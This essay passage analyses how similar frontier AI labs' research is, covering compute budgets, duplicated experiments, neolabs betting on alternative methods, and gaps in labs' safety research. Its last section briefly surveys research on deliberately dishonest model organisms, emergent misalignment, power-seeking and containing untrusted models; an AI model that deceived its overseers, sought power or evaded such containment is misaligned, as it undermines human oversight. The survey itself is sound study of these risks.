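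Noam Shazeer moved from Google to OpenAI, and Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. A company can forbid a former employee to take code or documents, but the employee will still remember roughly which ideas worked and which didn't. A move can therefore make two labs' methods more alike, but it can also increase variety if the new employer tests an idea that the old one rejected. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell which effect Shazeer's move has had.

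### At which level the labs are alike

The labs are most alike in the broad design of their models and the order of training. Nearly all the evidence suggests that they train transformers or transformer hybrids, first on text and then with reinforcement learning. The labs differ more in the details of attention. They use several designs, and a good one can spread to rivals.

Data is harder to judge. DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, while Solar Open 2's developers cut a pool of 20 trillion to 10 trillion by selecting for quality and rarity. These figures show how much text each lab used but little about what it contained. Raschka thinks differences in quality between recent models come largely from data and training methods. If he is right, the labs may differ most in the parts of their work that are least visible to outsiders. Their products also differ in price, openness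 and the tasks they are trained for.

How much this similarity correlates the labs' results depends on the goal. Suppose the shared method can reach a goal with probability s, and that if it can, each of two labs independently makes it work with probability r. The correlation between their results is then

r(1 − s)/(1 − sr).

The table applies this to two hypothetical goals. As in the original two-approach example, the labs split the prize if both succeed, and the alternative method works or fails independently of the shared one.

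| | Next year's improvement | A much more ambitious goal |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the shared method can reach it | 95% | 50% |
| Chance that each lab then makes it work | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation between the labs | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| A planner moves one lab if the alternative's chance exceeds | 63% | 13% |
| A lab moves by itself if the alternative's chance exceeds | 74% | 30% |

Even a planner would want a second lab to use the shared method for next year's improvement, unless the alternative was very promising. For the ambitious goal, a method with a 20% chance of success would be worth one lab's effort, but neither lab would choose it.

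## How much research the labs repeat and what it costs

Two labs can use the same method and still run different experiments, so the similarity of their methods doesn't show how much work they repeat. Outsiders can't count the repeats, because labs keep most of their experiments and dead ends secret. The best public evidence is what labs spend on experiments and how quickly they catch up with each other.

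### Why data-centre spending is a poor guide

Companies spend almost $1 trillion a year on data centres and other equipment for AI, but most of that isn't research spending. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier labs with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google, for example, also rents chips to other companies.

The labs use much of their compute for inference, running finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025. If the other four labs did the same, less than a quarter of the world's AI compute went into frontier R&D.

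A lab can't always move compute from serving customers to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company hosts a lab's model, the lab may not control the chips that run it.

### How labs divide their compute

The first detailed estimate was for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. The reported costs were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, so OpenAI would have spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024, and $5 billion on R&D compute including training. The documents dated from September, so they included projections for the rest of the year.

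Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which produced the models that OpenAI released. For GPT-4.5, it multiplied the number of chips by the hours they ran and the hourly rent per chip. For example, 70,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour each would cost about $400 million, and each of those numbers is within Epoch AI's range. The final runs for all the released models cost roughly $500 million, or about 10% of R&D compute. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Without the two-year assumption, R&D compute would be $4 billion and the final runs' share about 12%.

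Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Anthropic gave its own figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public. The table's 2026 figures come from the breakdown in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and its 2025 figures come from Epoch AI's estimate, which is based on press reports.

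| Developer and period | R&D compute | Serving customers | Final runs' share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Not known |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use | $2.4 billion, plus up to $0.6 billion for free users | Not known |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | Not estimated | 22.6% |
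| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | Not estimated | 12.3% |

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Its R&D compute in 2025 probably cost around $8 billion.

Anthropic's figure for 2026 is harder to interpret because it includes running Claude for the company's own staff. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models made 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Some of that work was research and some was on products. Anthropic treats its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it divides it.

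The final runs' shares of spending are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model, Hailuo, and falls to about 12% if Denain and Wu leave out Hailuo's training. The final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments or while researchers fix failed jobs.

Even so, all three developers for which there are estimates spent most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs. A planner would look for savings there, because each lab needs a final run to produce its own model but wouldn't need to repeat an experiment whose result it already knew.

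### How quickly rivals catch up

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. The company said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, but it hid the model's full reasoning and gave few details of the training. Other developers released reasoning models within months.

| Model | Release | Weeks after the o1 preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 |
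| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 |
| Mistral's Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 39 |

Some labs had started before o1 came out, so these gaps don't measure how long it took to copy it. DeepSeek published its GRPO method in February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, and was probably already running some of the same experiments as OpenAI. A lab that started only after seeing o1 could skip the experiments needed to find out whether the idea worked at all.

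The lag between open-weight and closed models is a broader measure of how quickly rivals catch up. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months since January, slightly more than it measured in October 2025. The gap also varies by skill, and in October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Because these estimates compare only results, they don't show whether open models caught up using the same methods as the leader.

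A short lag may mean that followers learn cheaply from the leader, quickly repeat much of its work, or both. Suppose a leader spends 100 on R&D compute, including 10 on its final training run. A follower that learns from the leader which ideas worked might spend only 15, mostly on its own final run, while one that learns nothing might repeat all the experiments and spend 100. Both could release an equally good model four months after the leader.

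MiniMax and Z.ai together spent $357 million on R&D compute, about 7% of OpenAI's total for 2024. Even if every experiment they ran was a repeat, the waste was small compared with OpenAI's spending. The largest labs must therefore account for most of the money lost to duplication in AI, and their experiments are the hardest to see.

Denain and Wu looked in another way for evidence that followers can learn from leaders and run fewer experiments themselves. A follower that can skip experiments should spend a larger share of its R&D compute on final training runs than a leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to support a conclusion. Z.ai's low share is also ambiguous, because the company might have been repeating the leaders' experiments or trying its own ideas.

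Followers can also learn by distillation, which means training on another model's answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers probably include other AI labs distilling Claude. A lab that learns this way may copy an ability without repeating the experiments that produced it.

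DeepSeek's published costs show that a lab following a competitor can spend little on its final training run. Its researchers reported in 2025 that training R1 from an existing base model cost about $294,000. The final run for that base model, DeepSeek-V3, cost about $5.6 million. But DeepSeek left its earlier research and experiments out of the V3 figure, so these figures don't show how much it spent finding the right method or how much of that work OpenAI had already done.

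### The duplication parameter

Economists who study growth have a simple way to represent duplication across a whole industry. In a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, the rate at which researchers produce new ideas is

δL^λA^φ,

where L is research effort, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether existing ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. The duplication parameter is λ. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice as many ideas. If it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted, for example because more people make the same discovery. At 0.75, doubling effort yields 2^0.75, or 1.68 times the output.

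In 1993 the economist Samuel Kortum reported that studies of how patents respond to R&D spending had found exponents from 0.1 to 0.6. Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Frank Windmeijer estimated about 0.5 in 2002. Doubling effort would raise output by 7% if the exponent were 0.1 and by 52% if it were 0.6.

These studies are weak evidence about duplication in AI because they cover other industries and many innovations never become patents. They also mostly measure what happens when one firm spends more, whereas λ in Jones's model applies to everyone's research together. A firm that doubles its budget may get less than twice as many patents because it has already funded its best projects, even if no other firm has tried the projects it adds.

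Data for a whole economy have a different problem. In Jones's model, if research effort grows at a steady rate n, the stock of ideas eventually grows at

λn/(1 − φ).

Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and ideas by 1%. These rates fit a λ of 1 with a φ of −3, which would mean no duplication but ideas that get much harder to find. They fit a λ of 0.5 with a φ of −1 equally well, so we can't tell from steady growth alone which pair is right. The same problem arises in AI if progress slows while labs spend more.

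### An illustration with five labs

Suppose, purely for illustration, that five equally large labs each run the same number of experiments. All five run the same 60% of them, and the other 40% are unique to each lab. The shared experiments are worth one lab's 60%, and the unique ones add five times 40%. Together the labs do

0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 2.6

labs' worth of distinct research. The other 2.4 labs' worth, or 48% of the total, consists of repeats. If each lab spent $5 billion a year on experiments, the repeats would cost $12 billion.

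The 60% is an assumption, not an estimate. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption. It also shows which value of λ would give the same output from five labs if all experiments were equally useful.

| Experiments that all five labs share | Distinct research, in labs' worth | Equivalent λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 4.2 | 0.89 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 0.76 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 0.59 |
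| 80% | 1.8 | 0.37 |

A λ of 0.75 therefore corresponds to about 40% of experiments being shared. The patent studies would imply 60% or more if duplication were the only reason for their low exponents, but it probably isn't, so they don't support the 60% used here.

The result also depends on how many labs run each shared experiment. If only two labs ran each one, the five labs would do 3.5 labs' worth of distinct research instead of 2.6. In either case, a lab could correctly report that 60% of its experiments overlap with another lab's.

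Some repeats are useful because they confirm a result or help a lab learn to use it. If each repeat were worth a fifth as much as a new experiment, the five labs would do about 3.1 labs' worth of research.

Replacing the repeats with new experiments would also gain less than the table suggests, because labs have probably already chosen many of the best ideas. If the new experiments were half as useful on average, total output would rise from 2.6 to 3.8 labs' worth, rather than 5. Duplication would still have lost the labs almost a third of what they could have achieved with the same money.

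Real labs differ in size. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's median estimates ranged from the computing power of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips for OpenAI to 615,000 for xAI. A small lab that repeats a large lab's work wastes less money than two large labs that repeat each other's.

### What data would replace the assumption

The best replacement for the 60% would be an estimate based on the experiment records of at least two large labs. For each experiment, a researcher would need to know the question, method, model size, date, compute used and result. The researcher should weight the overlap by compute, because repeating one large training run can cost more than repeating thousands of small tests.

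To identify duplication, independent reviewers could show a lab's researchers another lab's earlier result and ask whether they would still have run their own experiment. If they would have skipped it, the second experiment was probably duplication. A shared topic wouldn't be enough, because repeating a test at a larger scale can add knowledge. The reviewers could also use the dates to check whether the second lab could have known the result in time, and so how much it would have saved if the first lab had published sooner.

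Labs are unlikely to show such records to their rivals, but an outside auditor could compare them in confidence and publish only the overlap. Google may be able to make a similar comparison by itself, because it merged two large research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023 and may have records of what each was doing before then. Those groups belonged to the same parent company and could talk to each other, so they might have overlapped less than competitors do.

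Company accounts could narrow estimates of what duplication costs, without revealing any methods, if labs reported separately what they spent on experiments, final training runs and internal use of their models. Outsiders would then know the most that duplication could cost, but they would still need the experiment records to know how much of the spending went to repeated work.

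## What the labs betting on other methods show

Since 2024, investors have funded dozens of expensive labs that are looking for an alternative to the shared recipe and have nothing to sell. These labs, which the press calls "neolabs", put research before products. Nobody would fund them if markets neglected every alternative. How much money they have and what they spend it on therefore tests the argument that companies neglect technology that pays off late.

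### How much money the new labs have

Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 labs founded by researchers over two years, which had raised a total of $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and just over half had published code, often for research demonstrations.

Other totals are higher. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* reports more than 40 labs and $40 billion in funding over three years, though the firm invests in several of them and benefits if the trend looks important. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists 12 labs that had raised about $30 billion by May 2026. More than half of that went to Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded, so the total depends heavily on which companies are included.

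These sums are small compared with mainstream spending. The Economist's figure of $23 billion is less than half of what OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026. Radical Ventures estimates that frontier labs have raised nearly $400 billion, while new labs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion, about 4% of the combined total.

Whether 4% is too little depends on how promising the alternatives are. In the two-period example based on Acemoglu's model, a planner would spend about that share on an equally valuable alternative with a 30% chance of taking over, or on one ten times as valuable with a 3.5% chance. A scientist working for profit would spend about 0.3% in either case. If those odds are roughly right, investors are behaving more like the planner than the scientist. The comparison is rough, because some of the $15 billion pays for conventional methods and the frontier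 labs spend much of their money on serving customers.

### What the labs do differently

The table sorts some of the labs by method. The funding figures come from Etzioni, Singh and press coverage of individual labs.

| Group | Labs and money raised | Difference from the shared recipe |
|---|---|---|
| World models | World Labs ($1.2 billion), AMI Labs ($1.03 billion), Odyssey ($310 million in June 2026) | Learn largely from images and video, though some use transformers |
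| Reinforcement learning without human text | Ineffable Intelligence ($1.1 billion) | Drops pretraining on text but keeps reinforcement learning |
| Data efficiency | Flapping Airplanes (at least $1 billion) | Aims to train models on much less data |
| Continual learning | Core Automation (not known), Noeri ($110 million) | Models keep learning after release |
| Text diffusion | Inception ($50 million) | Writes many tokens at once but still learns from text |
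| Undisclosed | Safe Superintelligence ($8 billion) | Not known |
| Apparently the shared recipe | Reflection AI ($2.1 billion), Thinking Machines Lab ($2 billion) | Mainly openness or customisation |

### World models

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is developing the world models he favours. A robot with a good world model could compare several plans before trying any of them, which would save a lot of trial and error. Transformer notes that so far this works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

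Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints from LeCun's circle that offer a proof supporting the world-model approach but also find that current models are still brittle. According to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, AMI co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September that AMI was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or timetable. AMI does not yet have a product to compare with a mainstream model.

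World Labs, co-founded by the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, has more to show. Its *Atlas* (2026) presents a model pretrained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. The model generates up to a minute of video and rebuilds real scenes in 3D from as little as one photograph. The company says the model does this better than specialised models.

But Atlas is a transformer combined with diffusion, and World Labs says it improves with more training compute. It differs from a language model more in its data and output than in its basic method. A shortage of good training text would hurt World Labs less than OpenAI, but if transformers stopped benefiting from scale, both would probably suffer.

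Odyssey's results show why the new labs' scores need checking. Its Odyssey-3 model turns a written description into an environment that a user can explore. The company reported 66.1 points on Physics-IQ Verified, a test of how well a model's videos follow the laws of physics. According to Inc. Russia, that score came from a single run in which Odyssey's software picked the best of eight videos for each task, but the test's rules require four runs for a record. Without the selection, the average over four runs was 63.37. Odyssey also says that a controller trained on about two hours of play in one video game could play another without further training. That result would be more impressive if outsiders confirmed it.

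### Reinforcement learning without human text

Ineffable Intelligence is David Silver's company. Silver led Google DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo. The company's idea is that a model trained on human text mostly recombines what people already know, while an agent that acts in an accurate simulator can discover something new. The agent needs clear feedback, such as a won game, a solved equation or a molecule that binds to its target.

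A good precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which Silver's team trained in 2017 entirely by self-play, without human games. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Ineffable had no product in May 2026, when Etzioni gave its valuation as $5.1 billion.

Ineffable's method would avoid a shortage of text but not a shortage of tasks that a computer can grade. Its chances of success are therefore still correlated with those of the shared recipe, though less than a conventional lab's are.

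Induction Labs has tested a related idea on a smaller scale. Its model explores an environment by itself and generates its own training data. The company says the model reached up to five times as many different situations as a fixed strategy did. It used the data to train a model that simulates a computer's command line, and IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports the company's claim that this model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that task. The task is narrow, while Sol is a general model. The lab says only that this stage of training used no human supervision, so the model may have learned from human text earlier.

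### Learning from less data and learning after release

Flapping Airplanes has the least conventional founders in the table. Ben Spector was a 25-year-old doctoral student on leave from Stanford when the lab raised $180 million in January 2026, and Mint reported that the lab had 11 employees, including an 18-year-old high-school student. Its early interests included training models on less data. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports a further $1 billion round in October, and *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) gives a $6 billion valuation for what appears to be the same deal.

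Little is public about how Flapping Airplanes' method works. Radical Ventures groups the lab with others that build energy-based models, which score whole answers against a set of constraints and search for the best one. If the lab does find a way to learn from less data, frontier labs might be able to add it to the recipe they share.

Core Automation wants models to keep learning after release. Its founders are Jerry Tworek, once a firm believer in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, a former leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), a Chinese article based on an interview with them, explains that a model can use new information in its prompt but loses it when the conversation ends. Developers can instead retrain the model on new data, but this takes a lot of computation and can make it forget what it knew. Tworek wants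 to build a way of learning into the architecture itself.

Anil also complains that a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how much it can compute before producing each token. Reasoning models get around this by generating more tokens, which is slow and expensive. The looped design that OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra is another way around it, so at least one frontier lab may already be working on the same problem. The founders say the next architecture doesn't have to abandon the transformer completely.

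Noeri is also working on continual learning but stays closer to existing models. Noeri says its system studies a company's data and improves the instructions, tools and choice of model for each step, retraining the models only where worthwhile. Co-founder Yejin Choi says a small specialised system beat GPT-5 on one research group's tasks, but Noeri has published no independent comparison, Inc. Russia reports. GPT-5 was also more than a year old when Noeri announced its funding in November 2026. Because the system relies partly on mainstream models, it would do little to protect against their shared weaknesses.

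Claude Fable 5.2's high score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the shared recipe can already produce models that learn a good deal by trial and error. Tworek's objection still stands, because a model that keeps notes during a game hasn't permanently learned anything.

### Secret methods and familiar ones

Safe Superintelligence (SSI), Sutskever's company, has raised the most money and disclosed the least information of any lab in the table. In July, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI, according to *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). SSI had no product but planned to have ten times as much compute within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026) reports that Nvidia had rare access to SSI's research and that Sutskever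 said publicly that some of it was worth scaling.

In August an investor said SSI would launch its first language model within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported speculation that the model could update its weights while reading a document. No launch appears to have followed. If the speculation was accurate, SSI is working on the same problem as Core Automation, but outsiders can't tell whether it was.

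Thinking Machines Lab's best-known release, Tinker, lets researchers fine-tune existing models. Reflection AI raised its money to build an open-source model. Both may be testing unusual ideas privately, but what they have made public adds little variety.

Other new labs want AI systems to do more of the research. Jeff Dean left Google in August and co-founded Discovery Loop, which has raised $1.2 billion. By December, its agents had run more than 5,000 rounds of improvements to its models and infrastructure, according to UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*. Automating research this way might lead to a new method or just refine the shared one faster.

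None of the new labs appears to have published a general model that competes with the best mainstream ones. Zvi wrote in *AI #197* in early December that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model and that he still mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Alternatives inside the frontier labs

Some of these ideas began in large companies. Meta paid for LeCun's early work on his alternative to language models. Radical Ventures counted more than 40 founders of new labs who came from DeepMind, which exceeds the total from the other three frontier labs in its count. Google DeepMind also has world models. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a text description into an environment that a user can explore for a few minutes.

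Google DeepMind demonstrated a text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It wrote much faster than Google's other models and roughly matched the small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on several coding tests, but it did clearly worse on a difficult science test. Radical Ventures' partners say in *Conversation on The Rise of NeoLabs* that big labs are unlikely to pursue diffusion language models because their existing plans are so productive. Google did try one, which fits the earlier finding that firms with many projects tend to diversify. Even if the partners are right, that would not prove that big labs neglect diffusion models, because a planner might also prefer the more productive method.

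Large companies also invest in labs that are trying other methods. Alphabet has invested in SSI and Discovery Loop, and Google in Ineffable. Nvidia has a stake in nine of Etzioni's 12 labs. In Dasgupta and Maskin's original two-approach example, a lab that moves to approach B loses less than its rival gains, so an investor with equal shares in both labs would want one of them to move. Shared investors could therefore correct some of the bias towards similar research, at least when they decide which new labs to fund.

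### Whether capital follows ideas or founders

The funding is good evidence against the simplest version of the neglect argument, because investors are paying for research long before it earns revenue. But they may not have to wait as long as Acemoglu's scientist, who can't earn anything from an alternative until customers switch to it. A lab's investors can sell the company to someone who expects the switch. AMD agreed in September to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in shares, according to CNA's *AMD to buy Fei-Fei Li's World Labs in $8.2 billion bet*. World Labs had raised only $1.2 billion.

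But AMD is paying partly for people. Li will become its chief scientist, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion* reports that AMD expects the deal to help it plan future chips. The sale doesn't prove that the method works, though the team will continue its research.

Etzioni argues that investors are "pricing CVs, not products". The founders of nearly every lab on his list came from DeepMind, OpenAI, Berkeley or Stanford. He cites an investor who described a meeting with Thinking Machines as "the most absurd pitch meeting" because its founder, Mira Murati, couldn't answer questions about what she was building.

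The amounts fit his argument fairly well. World Labs, AMI and Ineffable have publicly described methods that differ from language models, and together they had raised $3.3 billion by May. That was 11% of the total raised by Etzioni's 12 labs, or a quarter if we leave out Project Prometheus. SSI, which had described no method, had raised $3 billion.

Flapping Airplanes, whose founders were not famous, is the main counterexample, although Dean invested in it and Andrej Karpathy advised it. A strong research record is also a sensible reason to trust someone's judgement about an untested idea, but investors who rely on it may miss good ideas from people they haven't heard of.

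It is harder to judge whether investors funded other methods too late. Quarterly funding for AI model companies other than frontier labs stayed below $1 billion until early 2024 and rose sharply after SSI's launch. LeCun published his plan in 2022 but did not raise money for AMI until 2026, though he had Meta's resources in between. Investors may have ignored alternatives for too long, or they may have reasonably waited until ChatGPT showed how valuable a successful lab could be.

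The evidence suggests that investors do fund alternatives when they expect a large return. But the money goes to a narrow group of people, and less of it pays for distinct methods than the headline totals imply.

### Results to look for by the end of 2028

SSI's extra compute should be running by about July 2027, so the end of that year is a reasonable time to first check whether markets find good alternatives. The case that they do would be stronger if independent tests at several model sizes had shown that a lab's different method improves faster with compute than a transformer does. It would be stronger still if investors then funded lesser-known teams working on the same method.

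The case that other methods are neglected would be stronger if a lab with results like that couldn't raise enough money or get enough chips, while famous founders without results still could. If an alternative method succeeded using ideas and hardware available before 2022, that would also suggest the money came too late. If the method needed much larger computers or data from recent language models, earlier funding might not have helped.

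It also matters whether the labs stick with their original methods. Thinking Machines has already lost two founders to OpenAI and another to Meta. In October, Zvi's *AI #190* mentioned that Nvidia is to buy Reflection. If most of Etzioni's 12 labs close, sell themselves or move to the shared recipe by the end of 2027 without seriously testing their ideas first, the variety will have been mostly temporary.

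If the other methods all failed, that alone would be weaker evidence against betting on them than it seems. Six methods that each had an independent 10% chance of success by the end of 2028 would all fail 53% of the time, and a planner might still have funded all six.

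## Whether the labs' safety research is too uniform

Labs have different incentives for safety research than for capabilities research. A lab that finds a way to make models safer can usually publish it without losing customers, and its rivals' models become safer too. But labs have little commercial reason to do safety research that doesn't improve their products, reputation or standing with regulators, so the main danger is that they all leave the same work undone.

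### What the labs published up to 2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is the best baseline. It covers papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on preventing large-scale harm from misuse or accidents. The corrected version has 80 papers in nine categories, and its table also includes two categories with no papers. IAPS's summary of the study gives 61 papers in eight categories because it describes an earlier version, from which faulty code had excluded some relevant papers.

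| Category | What researchers try to do | Papers | Expected effort by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Train models on people's judgements, including of work that is hard to judge | 31 (39%) | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Explain a model's internal computations | 19 (24%) | Stays high |
| Robustness | Make models behave well on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | Stays high |
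| Safety evaluations | Test for dangerous abilities and tendencies | 9 (11%) | Stays high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measure and reduce attempts to gain power | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
| Honest AI | Make models report what they believe | 3 (4%) | Grows somewhat |
| Safety by design | Replace deep learning with something easier to prove safe | 2 (3%) | Stays low |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 (3%) | Grows somewhat |
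| Model organisms of misalignment | Build simple models with a dangerous trait in order to study it | 1 (1%) | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | Prevent harm from interactions between AI systems | 0 | Stays low |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limit the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 | Grows somewhat |

The first four categories account for 86% of the papers. Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by asking whether each kind of research improves a company's reputation, helps it comply with regulation or makes its products more useful. Training on human feedback does all three, because it makes chatbots less offensive, less likely to break the law and more helpful. Customers barely notice interpretability, but it attracts skilled researchers and may help a company meet rules that require it to explain an AI system's decisions.

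Companies have weaker incentives to work on the three areas they were expected to keep neglecting. A company that builds a deceptive model to study deception may alarm the public, encourage regulation and increase its legal liability for a flaw it knew about. When several companies' AI systems cause harm together, it is hard to say which company is to blame. Safety by design takes years, and the resulting systems may be less capable at first.

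The labs didn't all make the same choices. Anthropic produced most of the interpretability papers, 12 out of 17 according to the study's text, though its table gives 19. Anthropic's actual share was probably lower. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy estimated that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability work. Delaney replied that the search had found only papers with certain words in the title or a link on the company's website.

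Conmy also thought the human-feedback category was very broad. It includes both routine improvements to chatbots and speculative methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. The 39% figure therefore doesn't show that the labs were all running similar experiments. It also doesn't measure the quality of the research, since a minor paper counts as much as a major one.

### Which forecasts held up

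Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) provides a rough check on the forecasts. For the year to the end of November 2025, it lists 21 outputs from Anthropic, 14 from Google DeepMind, 13 from OpenAI and six from Meta. Its reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and aren't specialists in most of the subjects, so the counts are a guide to what the labs worked on but don't measure how much they did.

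Delaney and colleagues' forecast about model organisms was wrong. They allowed that Anthropic might continue such work against its incentives, but they didn't expect the area to grow as much as it did. Anthropic tested lie-detection techniques on a varied set of deliberately dishonest models. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in many other ways. Arb Research lists 17 outputs on emergent misalignment from labs and outsiders together. Delaney and colleagues may have underestimated how useful it is for a developer to know which kinds of training make a model misbehave.

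Multi-agent safety remained a small field. Arb Research estimates that about ten people work full-time on the theory of aligning multiple AIs and 10 to 15 on tools for it, compared with more than 500 on training current models to behave better. Google DeepMind helps fund some of this work outside the company, and before 2024 it published relevant papers that the earlier count missed.

The forecast about safety by design has held up best. Arb Research's examples include AI systems that come with mathematical guarantees and a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions but doesn't act on its own. The people it names for these projects work mainly outside frontier labs, and so do most of the funders. A lab would have to set aside the shared recipe to build such a system, so the arguments about neglected alternatives to that recipe also apply here.

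Delaney and colleagues were right that companies would take up research on containing untrusted models. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both had teams working on it. Outside researchers developed the idea first, which suggests that labs may start work on a neglected area once someone else has shown that it is practical.

Labs also sometimes move away from a crowded area. Sparse autoencoders are a popular interpretability tool meant to break a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on them and related methods in a single year, and describes the funders as "everyone, roughly". Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the tool did poorly on practical tasks, gave it lower priority and published the negative results. A lab loses little by warning its rivals about a dead end in safety research, whereas it has good reason to keep quiet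 about one in capabilities research.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also tested each other's models for signs of misalignment. A lab that tests another lab's model repeats some of the developer's work, but it may notice problems the developer missed, so a planner would probably want more of this repetition.

### What the labs leave out together

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 safety and reliability papers published between January 2020 and March 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI produced 383 of them, and six American universities produced the other 795. The companies increasingly focused on alignment and testing before release, and left most research on bias to academics. Neither set of papers includes much research on how people use AI products after release.

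Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They found at least one of these subjects in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. The table shows their counts for five subjects as a share of each group's total, after adjusting for shared authorship.

| Subject | Companies' papers | Universities' papers |
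|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Finance | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Medicine | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Misinformation | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Influence on behaviour, including persuasion and flattery | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The share of papers about accuracy was twice as high at the companies as at the universities. This fits the incentives that Delaney and colleagues describe, because an accurate model is safer and easier to sell. Misinformation harms people who may not be customers, so a company gains less by studying it.

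It could be efficient for companies to study models while universities study their effects on people. A university with a teaching hospital is better placed than OpenAI to study medical errors. But Strauss and colleagues point out that companies have records of how people use their products and seldom share them, so academics can't fully make up for what the companies leave unstudied. None of the papers in their sample covered addiction to AI or relationships with it. *Brainrot* (2026) also argues that developers and researchers overlook addiction, as well as the loss of skills among people who rely on AI.

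The 4% figure understates what the companies do. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms for a subject, and Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. According to Arb Research, OpenAI's system cards now contain a large amount of its public safety work.

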